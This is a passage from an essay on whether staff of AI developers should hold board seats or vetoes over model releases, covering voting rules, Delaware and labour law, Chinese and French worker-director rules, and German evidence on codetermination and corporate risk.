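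They also acknowledge a serious risk, because employees may lack the information to make good decisions, and the public cannot rely on them when a small elite among them stands to make a great deal of money. They suggest that companies cultivate a sense of responsibility among staff, but this would depend largely on the managers whom staff are supposed to restrain.

### Would staff who see a danger want to stop?

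This risk exposes a gap in Ferreras's argument. She gives good reasons to think that staff know more than regulators or investors, but a veto protects the public only if staff want to use it. An engineer may understand a model's dangers and still favour its release, perhaps because a rival is about to release something worse. Other engineers may accept the risk because they value the benefits or own shares in the company.

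Her criticism of whistleblower protection also applies to worker votes. If a generous leaving package can buy an employee's silence, a generous grant of shares can influence their vote. A whistleblower can act alone, while a veto needs a majority of the workers' representatives. Perhaps a few dozen people at a large developer have seen the most alarming test results, and thousands of colleagues who have not would outvote them in an election. Palladino's proposal for separate voting districts, one for each major occupational group, might help if safety researchers had their own district.

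Ferreras also quotes an open letter in which AI workers said that current and former employees were among the few people able to hold their companies to account. But in the same letter, the workers doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be sufficient. Ferreras could reply that they had voluntary arrangements in mind, whereas she wants a legal requirement.

Her main answer to the motive problem is that staff hold many different ethical concerns, of the kind society would want to influence the design of AI. Staff do not have to be selfless for this to help, because under a dual majority they only need to object sometimes to things that investors would accept. This is a reasonable answer for dangers on which the two groups disagree, but a dual majority offers no protection when both expect to profit.

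Her committee also replies that worker directors should belong to the main trade unions, so that they look beyond the interests of one company. A union with members in hospitals, schools and banks has reason to care if an AI model makes cyberattacks easier, even when the developer's staff would gain from selling the model. However, few employees of American AI developers belong to a union, and a union might care more about jobs lost to AI than about rare disasters. The committee also wants companies to identify the workers in their supply chains, such as people in poorer countries who prepare training data, and eventually to include them in the system of representation. Most of these workers own no shares in the developer, so they would have less to gain from a rushed launch, but they would also know less about the finished model.

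Someone who values employees' knowledge but doubts their motives could let them give evidence and leave the decision to others. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI developers and national governments. For a single company, the Collective Intelligence Project suggests a council of experts and members of the public that could hold a board seat. These bodies would have no shares to protect, but they would depend on AI developers and their staff for information about the danger.

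### One release under four voting rules

Suppose a board of 20 must approve a new model before its release. All the owners' directors want to release it, and all the worker directors think it is too dangerous.

With a third of the 20 seats, rounded up to seven, the worker directors lose the vote by 13 to seven. With 40%, they lose by 12 to eight. With half, the vote is tied at ten each, and under the German rule the chair's casting vote then approves the release. Only the dual majority stops the release, because it requires a majority of each group and all ten worker directors vote against.

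Now suppose staff want the release and most of the owners' directors want to delay it, perhaps because they fear lawsuits. On a board with eight worker directors, the other 12 would delay the release by nine votes to three if they decided alone, but with the worker directors voting, the release wins by 11 votes to nine.

The table also shows this second case under the other rules, again with three owners' directors in favour of the release.

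| Rule | Staff oppose the release, all owners' directors support it | Staff support the release, only three owners' directors do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One third (7 worker seats) | Released, 13 to 7 | Not released, tied at 10 to 10 |
| 40% (8 worker seats) | Released, 12 to 8 | Released, 11 to 9 |
| Half, with the chair's casting vote (10 worker seats) | Released by the casting vote after a 10 to 10 tie | Released, 13 to 7 |
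| Dual majority (10 worker seats) | Blocked by the workers' side | Blocked by the owners' side |

Ordinary seats give staff more influence, whatever outcome they want. The eight directors who pushed through the release could also have blocked one that the other 12 supported by nine to three, again by 11 votes to nine. Extra seats increase that influence whether staff support a release or oppose it.

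Palladino points out that ordinary seats can also work as a veto if the company's rules require more than a simple majority. When decisions need only a majority, she argues, the other directors can always override a third or 40% of the board. But if a decision needs two thirds, a third of the seats is enough to block it. She has mergers and dissolutions in mind, but a developer could apply the same rule to model releases. On a board of 20, a release would then need 14 votes, and seven worker directors could block it.

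A dual majority makes blocking easier still, because five opponents in a chamber of ten are enough to produce a tie, which is not a majority. Five people out of 20 could therefore stop a dangerous model, or one that fixed a security flaw in its predecessor. Five of the owners' directors could block a release in the same way, so staff could never use the dual majority to force through one that most of those directors opposed.

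The effect of a staff veto depends on what the board is voting on. The example assumed that a model stays unreleased until the board approves it. At OpenAI, releases do not wait for a board vote, so a model can go ahead unless someone intervenes. If the board needed a dual majority to intervene, staff could veto the order to halt, and the release would proceed. A staff veto over dismissals could likewise protect a reckless chief executive, and it might have kept OpenAI's board from removing Altman in 2023. For the dual majority to restrict releases, its designers would have to require both chambers' approval before a release and let either chamber order a halt alone.

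## What the law permits and which workers would vote

An AI developer can give its staff board seats without a new law. OpenAI's business, Anthropic and Alphabet are all Delaware corporations, and Delaware law leaves the design of a board largely to the company's charter. But the people who now control the company would have to agree.

### How a Delaware company could add staff seats

Delaware law lets shareholders elect directors, and bondholders too if the charter says so, but it gives employees as such no vote. A company that wants its staff to elect directors must therefore make them shareholders of some kind, or find a shareholder who will vote as they choose.

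Under the first route, the charter can create a class of shares with the sole right to elect a certain number of directors. The company could issue one such share to every employee, with no claim on profits, and take it back when the employee leaves. Only the class that elects a director can remove that director without cause, so managers could not get the other shareholders to vote out the director the employees chose. Anthropic's Class E employee shares have limited voting rights, and the company could add the right to elect a director.

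To amend the charter, the board must propose the change and holders of a majority of the votes must then approve it. If the amendment would harm the special rights of a class of shares, that class normally votes separately as well. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin could together pass or block the change. Anthropic's founders have most of the votes on general matters, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust could probably block an amendment that took away one of its board seats.

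The second route needs no amendment. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's business, so it could promise to appoint one the staff elect. Anthropic's trust could do the same with one of its four seats. Both bodies would presumably keep the right to refuse a candidate they thought would harm their mission, so the staff vote would be closer to a nomination than an election.

A charter can also require more than a simple majority of directors for specified decisions. Venture capital investors often obtain terms that bar the company from taking certain steps without the consent of a director they elected. A developer could offer its staff the same kind of consent right over model releases, which would give them much of the power they would have under Ferreras's dual-majority board.

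Alphabet and, since its listing in November 2026, Anthropic have less freedom because their shares trade publicly. The main US exchanges require most directors to be independent, and employees do not count as independent. A company with a controlling shareholder can opt out of that rule, but employees still cannot sit on its audit committee. The exchanges also restrict new share classes that weaken existing shareholders' votes, so a developer would find it easier to create a share class for staff before it lists.

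Worker directors are rare in the United States, but the carmaker Chrysler put the president of the United Auto Workers on its board in 1980, during its rescue from bankruptcy. A weaker option is to give staff the board's papers without a vote. American Compass, a conservative think tank, says the retailer Toys "R" Us invited three former employees in 2019 to join a "mirror board", which saw board-level information and advised the directors.

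### What a worker director would owe the company

Every director of a Delaware company, including one elected by staff, owes duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires directors to make informed decisions, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests before their own.

*Lifting Labor's Voice* (2022), by former Delaware chief justice Leo Strine with Kovvali and Williams, points out that German directors must consider employees and society as well as shareholders, so a worker director there has no more of a conflict of interest than any other director. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation, however, may help staff or the public only where this also serves the shareholders in the long run. At Alphabet, a worker director who wanted to stop a dangerous release would have to argue that the release would eventually cost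 the company money.

One of Strine's judgments would help with that argument. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no system for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the business. A worker director could warn the other directors that they might be personally liable if they had no way of learning about failed safety tests. But the judgment would not oblige directors to act on every bad result.

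At OpenAI and Anthropic, which are public benefit corporations, a worker director could also appeal to the company's public purpose. Under terms Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission when deciding questions of safety and security. A worker director there could not lawfully vote for a risky release in order to raise the value of colleagues' shares, though it would be very hard to prove that this was the reason.

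Even a lone worker director would have a useful right to information. Delaware lets any director inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their role as a director, and a court can enforce this right. A director who had seen only a summary of a model's safety tests could ask for the full results, but would have to keep them confidential.

The director's ordinary job would be less secure than in Germany, where the law protects worker directors from dismissal and reprisals. American companies can usually dismiss employees without giving a reason. If the charter reserved the seat for a current employee, managers could remove a troublesome director by firing him or her, unless the charter or an employment contract prohibited this.

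The rest of the board could also keep a worker director out of important discussions. German companies have done this through owner-controlled committees, according to early studies cited by Strine and colleagues. Delaware boards can also delegate much of their work to committees, so workers would need a guaranteed seat on the committee that reviewed new models.

### The federal ban on company-run staff bodies

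Federal labour law is a bigger obstacle to the staff councils that support worker directors in Europe than to board seats for workers. Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act, passed in 1935, forbids an employer to dominate a labour organisation, interfere with its formation or operation, or support it financially. At the time, employers were setting up company unions, which they controlled, to keep independent unions out.

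The Act's definition of a labour organisation covers any committee in which employees take part and which exists at least partly to deal with the employer about grievances, pay, hours or working conditions. American Compass concludes that this makes a works council illegal unless the workplace also has a union. Strine and colleagues write only that the section "arguably" prevents employers from introducing one.

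Volkswagen ran into the ban at its factory in Chattanooga, Tennessee. It wanted a German-style works council, so in 2014 it supported a campaign by the United Auto Workers to organise the plant. The workers voted against the union and got no council either, though they voted for the union ten years later. Congress had tried to relax the ban in the 1990s with the TEAM Act, but President Clinton vetoed it at the unions' urging. American Compass, which thinks the Act lacked protection against sham organisations, would let workers vote to set up a council, choose its members without the employer's interference and send at least one of them to the board.

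Whether section 8(a)(2) applied to a staff committee at an AI developer would depend on what the committee discussed and what powers it had. A committee that discussed only whether a model was safe to release would probably be lawful, because it would deal with the product. If it also took up the workload of safety researchers, or the punishment of an engineer who refused a task, it would start to resemble a labour organisation. The usual remedy is an order to dissolve the committee, so the company would risk little, but the staff could lose it in the middle of a dispute.

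Giving the committee more power might make it safer from this ban. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, has held that a group does not "deal with" management if it makes managerial decisions itself. A committee with a binding veto over releases would fit that description better than one that sends recommendations to the chief executive.

However, its members could lose the Act's protection because of that power. The Act covers employees but excludes supervisors, who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct other people. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make company policy or put it into effect. In 1980 it held that professors at Yeshiva University were managers because they effectively decided the curriculum, grading and admission standards. The university therefore did not have to bargain with their union. An AI developer might make the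 same argument about researchers who decide which models to release.

The ban probably does not affect a board seat on its own, since a board is not an organisation of employees. But a worker director without a works council would be much more isolated than a German one. In Germany, works councils and unions supply most of the candidates, who already have experience of management decisions, and then keep them informed once they are on the board. Strine and colleagues write that codetermination elsewhere "culminates, and does not begin, with board representation", so they would first reform labour law and create a board committee responsible for the whole workforce. That committee could set up works councils.

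### Developers that already fall under a worker-director law

Under China's revised Company Law, which took effect in July 2024, a company with 300 or more employees must have an employee representative on its board of directors, unless it has a separate board of supervisors that includes one. (Chinese supervisors monitor the directors but, unlike a German supervisory board, do not appoint them.) Staff choose the representative through a staff congress, a general meeting or another democratic procedure. The law sets no minimum share of board seats for employees, so one representative is enough.

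Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops the GLM AI models, is well above the threshold. It had around 800 employees in mid-2025, down from nearly 1,000, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to 640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Its employee director is Zhang Xiaohan, who manages its data-labelling operations and its chatbot. She was one of nine directors in June 2026, according to *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026), which Zhipu published under its formal English name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. Three of the other eight, including the chairman and the chief executive, belong to a group that holds about 30% of the shares.

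Zhang is an executive director as well as the employees' representative, and other Chinese companies combine the roles at a higher level. The chapter on directors and senior managers (*董事及高級管理層*) in a draft Hong Kong listing document from the software company Intsig describes Long Teng as both an employee representative and the deputy general manager in charge of AI technology. Someone in that position knows the technology well, but would have to scrutinise his own department.

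The Chinese rule can apply to Alibaba's and Tencent's Chinese subsidiaries but not to their parent companies' boards, because the parent companies are incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

France requires worker directors in public limited companies that have had at least 1,000 permanent employees in France, or 5,000 worldwide, for two years in a row. Subsidiaries' staff count towards both figures. The board must have two worker directors if it has more than eight other directors, and one otherwise. Mistral, the best-known French developer, is a simplified joint-stock company, a legal form to which this duty does not apply. Growth alone would therefore not oblige it to seat a worker director, but changing its legal form, for example before a stock market listing, could.

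Mistral's staff have a weaker right, because in French companies with at least 50 employees, delegates from the elected staff committee may attend board meetings and speak, but not vote. A simplified joint-stock company's own rules specify which governing body the delegates attend. British law gives employees no right to board seats, so Google DeepMind's London headquarters does not oblige it to provide them.

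### Who would count as a voter

A company or legislature that created staff seats would have to decide who counts as staff. Strine and colleagues explain that under German law, all employees aged 18 or over can vote, apart from certain top managers. Temporary workers can vote if the company expects them to stay for more than three months. Citizenship does not matter, but employees who work outside Germany normally have no vote.

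If a US law copied this last rule, Google DeepMind's researchers in London would have no vote for Alphabet's board, while people who sell advertising in New York would. Strine and colleagues found that the American bills they examined did not settle whether foreign staff could vote. They write that leaving out foreign staff treats them as less than equal, but including them might encourage companies to move American jobs abroad. Denmark has a partial compromise, under which employees elsewhere in the European Union can vote if the shareholders approve.

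The boundary between staff and managers would affect safety more directly. García's Reward Work Act uses labour law's definition of an employee, which excludes supervisors. The head of a testing team who hires and directs its members would probably have no vote, despite perhaps knowing more about a model's failures than anyone who can vote. In Germany, middle managers can vote.

Many of the people who label training data or rate a model's answers are contractors employed by outside firms, often in other countries. A rule limited to direct employees would exclude them, and the German rule for temporary staff would exclude those working abroad. Warren's bill would count contractors. These workers might care more than engineers do about disturbing material and low pay. Those are serious problems, but they are different from the risk that a finished model helps someone build a weapon. A worker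 director who depended on their votes might well spend more time on their working conditions than on release decisions.

The choice between one vote per person and one vote per share could matter even more. A developer might have 1,000 employees, of whom the first 100 to join hold 50 shares each and the other 900 hold two each. The early employees would have 10% of the votes if each person had one vote, but almost three quarters (5,000 of 6,800) if each share did. Voting by share might favour caution, despite the money the early employees had at stake in a launch, if they had joined because they worried about AI.

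### Whether a cautious minority could win a seat

Suppose the same 1,000 employees elect three directors, the number that either American bill would let staff choose on Anthropic's present board. About 300, mostly researchers, want a director who will press for slower releases. The other 700, including most of the sales staff, prefer candidates who promise faster growth. Everyone votes, and each group nominates three candidates.

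Under majority voting, each employee can vote for up to three candidates. The cautious candidates get 300 votes each and the others get 700 each, so the larger group wins all three seats.

Proportional voting gives a different result. German works councils use it, and so do elections of worker directors under the 1976 Act when more than one list of candidates competes. The 2004 Act on one-third representation uses majority voting instead. In the usual German method, officials divide each list's votes by one, two, three and so on, and give the seats to the highest results. The larger group's results are 700, 350 and 233, and the smaller group's are 300, 150 and 100. The three highest are 700, 350 and 300, so the cautious employees win one seat.

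With two lists, a group is certain of a seat if it has more than one vote in every *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of seats. The number of seats therefore matters as much as the voting method:

| Staff seats | Share of votes that guarantees one seat | Seats for the 300 under majority voting | Seats for the 300 under proportional voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | More than 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | More than 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
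| 3 | More than 25% | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | More than 14.3% | 0 | 2 |

China's rule does little for such minorities, because most companies need only one employee director. Kunshan Intelligent Technology's *Announcement on the Election of Employee Representative Director for the Third Board* (2026) describes a typical outcome, in which an assembly of employee representatives chose one director, who joined eight others. The *Regulations on the Implementation of Cumulative Voting System* of Zhaozhi, another company on the Shenzhen stock exchange, exclude the employees' representatives from cumulative voting, which lets a voter put several votes on one candidate. The exclusion makes no difference when there is only one seat to fill.

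Cumulative voting is probably the simplest way for an American developer to protect a minority, because Delaware law already allows it if the charter provides for it. Each employee would have three votes and could give all of them to one person, so the 300 cautious employees could put 900 votes behind a single candidate. The other 700 employees would have 2,100 votes, or 700 for each of three candidates, which is too few to keep that candidate off the board.

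The cautious employees could lose the seat if the electorate were wider. If 500 data workers joined the proportional election, and 50 of them voted for the cautious list and 450 for the other, the totals would be 350 and 1,150. The larger list would win all three seats, because a third of its total is 383, which is more than 350. If all 500 data workers instead voted for a list of their own, the cautious employees would still win nothing, because the three highest results would be 700, 500 and 350 (half of 700), all above the cautious list's 300.

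Turnout could matter more than any of these rules. If only 40% of the larger group voted, it would cast 280 votes, and under majority voting the 300 cautious employees would win every seat. Employees could realistically be that indifferent. Danish unions once struggled to persuade employees to use their right to board seats at all, according to a report that Strine and colleagues cite. A small group that cared greatly about safety might do best under majority voting if enough of its opponents did not vote.

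Proportional voting would protect a minority that wanted faster releases in the same way. If 700 employees were cautious and 300 wanted to beat a rival to market, the 300 would win one of the three seats.

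## What worker directors changed in companies' risk-taking

A cautious employee who wins a board seat still has to influence what the company does. Economists have studied the effects of worker directors most closely in Germany, because the law there, rather than the owners, decides which companies must have them. Two theories predict different effects.

### Two predictions

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued that workers who controlled a company would begin "eating it up" by turning its assets into income for themselves (quoted in Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, *Labor in the Boardroom*, 2019). They predicted that investors would then refuse to supply more money, leaving the country with less capital, fewer jobs and lower wages.

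Another version of the argument assumes only that workers bargain hard. Suppose a machine costs 100 and has a resale value of 40. Once the company has bought it, workers can bargain over everything it earns above 40. If they win a third of that, the machine must earn 130 before the owners get their 100 back, because workers take 30 of the 90 above the resale value. The owners will therefore not buy machines that would earn between 100 and 130, even though these would earn more than they cost. In general, for the owners to recover their money, a machine must earn *c* + (*c* − *r*) × *s*/(1 − *s*), where *c* is its cost, *r* its resale value and *s* the workers' share.

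If this theory were right, worker board seats would slow AI developers down even if staff never thought about danger, because investors would supply less money. The effect would be strongest for spending that a company cannot recover. If the machine in the example had no resale value, it would have to earn 150. An AI developer can resell its computer chips, but not the electricity it uses to train a model.

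Insurance theory starts from the fact that an investor can spread money over hundreds of companies, while a worker normally has one job and may have learned skills there that no other employer would pay for. Workers might therefore accept lower pay if the company promises to keep them on in bad times. But once bad times arrive, the owners gain from breaking this promise. *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism* (Kim, Maug and Schneider, 2018) suggests that worker directors can hold the owners to it, because they have influence when the board considers layoffs.

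Workers depend on the company for their jobs, which gives them a reason to dislike risks. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, while their possible gains are unlimited. Staff on a fixed salary earn the same whether a risk pays off a little or a lot, and they may lose their jobs if it fails. On this theory, worker directors should make a company safer, at least for the people who work there.

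Both theories are hard to test because companies with more worker directors also tend to be larger, and large companies differ from small ones in many other ways. The best studies therefore compare companies on either side of a legal boundary. Some use a 1994 cut-off date, which separates small companies that must give workers a third of the seats from slightly younger ones that have no worker directors. These studies measure the effect of having any worker directors. Others use the threshold of 2,000 employees, where the workers' share rises from a third to half, to measure the added effect of parity.

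### Investment after the 1994 reform

Until 1994 nearly every German stock corporation had to fill a third of its supervisory board with worker directors, however few people it employed. A reform removed this duty for companies with up to 500 employees, but only if they registered on or after 10 August 1994. Older companies had to keep their worker directors, and registering again did not exempt them. The parties agreed on the date in a political compromise only in late May, so founders had little time to plan around it.

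Jäger and colleagues compared stock corporations founded in the two years before the reform's cutoff date with those founded in the two years after. To rule out general differences between older and younger companies, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules the reform did not change. They found no sign that founders had waited for the date. Among small listed companies, workers held 29% of board seats in those founded before the date and about 3% in those founded after. The design is stronger than in most studies of codetermination because companies founded a few months apart should otherwise be much alike.

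In the main comparison, companies with worker directors paid wages between 1.2% lower and 2.5% higher than companies without them, depending on the method, and neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Workers also did not get a larger share of what their company produced. Companies with 10% higher output per worker paid about 0.7% more, and worker directors did not measurably change that relationship. This undermines the bargaining version of Jensen and Meckling's prediction, which requires worker directors to win more of the surplus.

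Giving workers a third of the board seats does not appear to have deterred investment. Companies with worker directors had roughly 55% to 80% more fixed assets (such as buildings, machines and patents) per worker. These estimates are very imprecise, and the difference in total fixed assets, though also large, was not statistically significant. Worker directors may have encouraged investment, but the estimated size of the increase is probably unreliable.

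Worker directors may favour investment because it makes jobs more secure. Berthold Huber, a union leader who sat on the supervisory board of Siemens, described the aim as the "long-term safeguarding of the company through investments and innovations". A less flattering explanation is that managers like to run bigger companies, and worker directors help them spend money that would otherwise go to shareholders. At an AI developer, either motive could lead the company to build more data centres.

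The reform seems to have had little effect on financial risk. In the first version of their paper, from November 2019, Jäger and colleagues found no clear change in leverage, the share of a company's funding that comes from debt. Companies with worker directors paid somewhat less interest on their debt, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Companies with and without worker directors closed at about the same rate, and roughly half of each group still existed after 20 years.

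A third of the seats may give workers too little power to make a company safer. Most of the companies in the study were also small, and fewer than 7% of the younger ones had reached 500 employees. The study therefore provides little evidence about how giving workers half the seats would affect a large company.

### Job security under parity

Kim and colleagues studied 142 much larger companies that belonged to Germany's two main share indices at some point between 1990 and 2008. About two thirds of their yearly observations came from companies with parity, and most of the rest from companies where workers held a third of the seats. They identified slumps, when other companies in the same industry cut employment by at least 5% without a quick recovery, and compared how many workers each company kept.

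During a slump, workplaces of companies with parity kept about 8% more of their staff than other workplaces did. White-collar and skilled manual workers were protected, but unskilled workers were not. Kim and colleagues checked the worker directors' backgrounds in 1990, 1999 and 2008 and found no unskilled workers among them. Worker directors seem to have protected people like themselves, which matters for AI developers whose boards might include engineers but nobody who labels training data.

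In exchange for this security, staff earned about 3.3% less than at companies without parity. This is consistent with the study of the 1994 reform because that study compared boards where workers held a third of the seats with boards where they held none, and covered mostly small companies.

Companies with more than 2,000 employees might protect jobs simply because they are large. To check this, Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis with false thresholds, in steps of 50 from 1,500 to 2,500 employees. The effect was strongest around the true threshold, as expected if board seats caused it. They also compared companies just above and just below 2,000 employees and found similar results. But slumps are rare, so there were few companies to compare, and the difference in jobs was no longer statistically significant when they halved the range of company sizes. The evidence is good but weaker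 than the evidence from the 1994 reform.

Job security for staff shifts risk to shareholders. Suppose a company has revenue of 100, a wage bill of 60 and other costs of 30, which leaves a profit of 10. If revenue and all costs fall by a tenth, profit falls to 9. If job security keeps the wage bill at 60, profit falls to 3. Operating leverage is the sensitivity of profit to revenue, and Kim and colleagues found that it was higher under parity.

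They also found that when a slump hit all of a company's workplaces, yearly operating profit fell by an amount equal to 3% of assets at companies without parity, and by 3.6 percentage points more at companies with it. But over good and bad years together, they found no difference in profits or share values between the two groups. The lower wages seem to have been just enough to compensate shareholders for the extra risk. All the benefit of parity would then go to staff, which would help to explain why companies rarely offer it voluntarily.

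*Board-Level Employee Representation and Risk Sharing Between Shareholders and Employees* (Udoieva-Wagner and Rapp, 2025) found the same pattern after the 1976 Act introduced parity. Companies' wage bills became less responsive to revenue, especially in industries with high staff turnover, and operating leverage rose. Because the study used a change in the law, it did not have to rely only on differences between large and small companies. But the Act applied only to large companies, so anything else that affected them in those years could distort the result.

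Job security also made companies slower to add staff. Kim and colleagues found that when employment in an industry was rising, workplaces without parity increased their staff by about 4%, and those with parity by roughly half as much. Managers have a reason to hire fewer people when they cannot easily dismiss them. This is a rare case in which German worker directors seem to have slowed a company down, but it only affected hiring. An AI developer could hire fewer people and still release models just as quickly.

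### Why safer jobs can go with more debt

Lin, Schmid and Xuan (2016), in *Employee Representation and Financial Leverage*, found that companies with parity borrowed more, even though staff who fear for their jobs might be expected to oppose debt because it makes bankruptcy more likely. They compared 103 companies in Germany with 1,500 to 2,500 employees from 2005 to 2013. Debt made up about half of these companies' funding on average, and its share was 11 to 14 percentage points higher just above the 2,000-employee threshold than just below it.

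The study found no such jump at false thresholds of 1,000, 1,500, 2,500 or 3,000 employees. It also followed 203 companies from 1972 to 1983, before and after parity was introduced. Companies that had to adopt it raised the debt share of their funding by about five percentage points more than the others. Both methods showed an effect in the same direction, but the estimates differ enough that its size remains uncertain.

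One possible explanation is that shareholders borrow to weaken the workers' bargaining position. A company that owes most of its cash to a bank can tell its staff that there is none left for a pay rise. More debt should make lenders more nervous, but Lin and colleagues found that companies with parity got better terms. In a sample of 253 loans, their interest margin over the market rate was roughly 1.5 percentage points lower. Their loans also ran for longer and came with fewer conditions. The loan evidence is closer to a correlation because it includes companies of all sizes, and only 61 of them had usable data on interest.

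Lin and colleagues prefer the explanation that banks and workers want similar things. A bank receives the same interest however well a company does, and most workers likewise receive the same wage, but both lose if the company fails. Worker directors who discourage gambles to protect jobs therefore also protect the bank's money. In support of this, Lin and colleagues found that companies with parity made fewer takeovers and had steadier profits and cash flows.

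Steadier earnings allow a company to carry more debt. If two companies each earn 10 in an average year, but the first earns between 8 and 12 and the second between 0 and 20, only the first can always pay interest of 6. A bank will therefore lend more to the first, and at a lower rate. If the owners take the loan, they use up some of the safety that the steadier business created. A company can therefore avoid risky projects and still be as likely to go bankrupt as before.

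Banks that owned shares in a company could discourage gambles themselves, so they had less need of worker directors. Among companies with a bank as a shareholder, parity made little difference to borrowing. A tax reform that took effect in 2002 encouraged German banks to sell their shares. Afterwards, companies without parity cut debt as a share of their funding by about seven percentage points, while companies with parity did not. This supports the view that worker directors reassured lenders.

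The steadier profits are hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that parity made profits fall further in a slump. Both can be true if companies with parity do better in ordinary years and worse in rare bad ones. The studies also covered different companies and years. Most measures of volatility reflect ordinary years, so they are a poor guide for anyone whose main worry about AI is a rare disaster.

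### Pensions and executives' pay

Worker directors also seem to have made companies more careful with pensions. Heusel's *Employee Representation and the Risk of Corporate Pension Plans* found that companies with parity took less risk in both funding their pension plans and investing the money. This is a convincing example of caution, but the risk falls directly on the people who elect the worker directors, since the money will pay for their retirement.

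How a board pays its chief executive could affect risks that staff do not bear. A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a price fixed today. The executive makes money if the share price rises but can ignore the option and lose nothing if it falls, so options reward risk-taking. Worker directors who want a safer company should therefore dislike options and prefer bonuses paid only after several years, when the results of a decision are clearer.

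In *Codetermination and CEO compensation*, Bigus, Grahn and Kieslich (2026) looked for these preferences at Germany's 160 largest listed companies between 2015 and 2022. They scored each company on the workers' share of board seats, the workers' share of the committee that sets pay, and whether the deputy chair was a worker director. Companies with higher scores were more likely to delay part of the chief executive's bonus. The evidence that they used fewer option plans was weak.

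Companies with higher scores also tied a larger share of the chief executive's pay to performance, which could encourage risk as well as effort. All of these results are correlations. Bigus and colleagues tried to control for other differences between companies, but they had no sharp cutoff like the 1994 date, so something else about these companies may explain how they pay their executives.

The companies with higher scores were also more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to targets that concern employees, such as working conditions. In principle, worker directors at an AI developer could ask for a safety target instead, and withhold a delayed bonus if a model caused serious harm after its release. The German pattern suggests that they might first use their influence to benefit their colleagues.

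### Why studies of share values disagree

Investors would probably resist worker directors at an AI developer if they expected their shares to lose value. Gorton and Schmid (2000), in *Class Struggle inside the Firm*, found a very large loss from parity representation in Germany. Petry, in *The wealth effects of labor representation on the board*, also found losses, but in different circumstances. He describes a 2006 study by Larry Fauver and Michael Fuerst that found gains.

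| Study | What it compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gorton and Schmid | Large listed companies with half or a third of seats for workers, 1989–1993 | Share value 26% lower with half, relative to the company's value in its accounts |
| Petry | Share prices around announcements of changes to boards, 1998–2008 | Fell when the first worker directors joined, rose when the last ones left |
| Fauver and Fuerst | Companies with different shares of worker seats | Higher value at moderate levels of representation |
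| Kim and colleagues | Large listed companies with half of the seats for workers or fewer, 1990–2008 | No clear difference |

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Gorton and Schmid measured the step from a third of the seats to half, while Fauver and Fuerst found gains at moderate levels of worker representation. Both could be right if the first worker directors mainly bring useful information and later ones mainly add bargaining power. But Petry found that share prices fell when the first worker directors arrived and did not fall significantly further when boards added more, which does not fit this account. He suggests that learning to negotiate with worker directors burdens a company mostly at the start.

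Company size is another source of disagreement. Large companies usually have parity and smaller ones do not, so a researcher can easily mistake an effect of size for an effect of worker directors. Gorton and Schmid used a flexible statistical method to remove the influence of size, but their result depends on how well that method worked. The five years they studied also include German reunification in 1990, when the prospect of cheap labour from the east gave staff an unusually strong reason to resist wage cuts and closures.

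Petry reduced the problem of company size by following the same company's share price over a short period. However, companies usually gain worker directors because they have grown and lose them because they have shrunk. Kim and colleagues found that most companies that lost parity had sold large parts of their business. Investors may have reacted partly to such news, so the change in the board may not have caused all of the movement in share prices.

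The event studies also found much smaller losses than the 26% that Gorton and Schmid reported. An early draft of Petry's study found that the 1976 Act lowered share prices only at companies that could expect five or more additional worker directors. Kim and colleagues cite the later, published version, which found that share values fell by 2.3% when a company moved to parity. They also cite Renaud's survey of four studies of share values, two of which found a loss and two no effect. A small loss or none seems more likely than a loss of 26%.

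Even a clear fall in share values would not prove that worker directors had made companies more cautious. As Gorton and Schmid acknowledge, share values could fall because staff used the company to protect themselves in bad years, which would be a form of caution, or because staff took a larger part of the profits.

### What carries over to AI developers

All of these studies measured financial risk to a company and its staff, through outcomes such as layoffs, debt, profits, pensions and share prices, and none measured harm to outsiders. A worker director who wants to protect jobs has good reason to oppose an AI model that could bankrupt the company through lawsuits, but not one that endangers the public without threatening the company's finances. Pollution and misconduct by companies with worker directors would be a closer comparison to the danger AI poses to the public.

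German companies also differ from AI developers in ways that weaken the evidence on financial risk. The companies that Kim and colleagues studied were 85 years old on average. Protection from layoffs is valuable to staff at an old company in an industry that sometimes shrinks, but staff at a company that doubles in size every year or two may hardly think about it. German law exempts companies whose main business is scientific research from codetermination, so Jäger and colleagues left them out. Their sample therefore lacks some of the companies most like an AI laboratory.

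The demand for AI researchers weakens the comparison further. Insurance theory assumes that workers would struggle to find an equally good job elsewhere, and Kim and colleagues found some support for this. The protection from parity was about five percentage points greater where a few employers dominated an industry, although this result was only weakly significant. An AI researcher whom several rivals would like to hire has much less to fear if the company fails, and might take a risk with its future that a German steelworker would refuse. Office and support staff are easier to replace, so they would have more reason to behave as the theory predicts.

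Lin and colleagues explained their results by comparing workers to banks, because neither gains much when a company does extremely well. An engineer whose equity awards are worth several years' salary does gain, and so has some of the same reasons to gamble as an outside investor. But the engineer also has more to lose than a diversified investor if the company collapses, and so still has some reason to be cautious.

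Competition could even lead worker directors to favor faster releases in order to protect jobs. Suppose an AI developer is losing customers to a rival, and its managers say it must release a new model within a month or dismiss a fifth of its staff. Proper testing would take three months. A worker director who cared about jobs the way German worker directors seem to would have a strong reason to vote for the early release.

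## When staff and owners both gain from harm to outsiders

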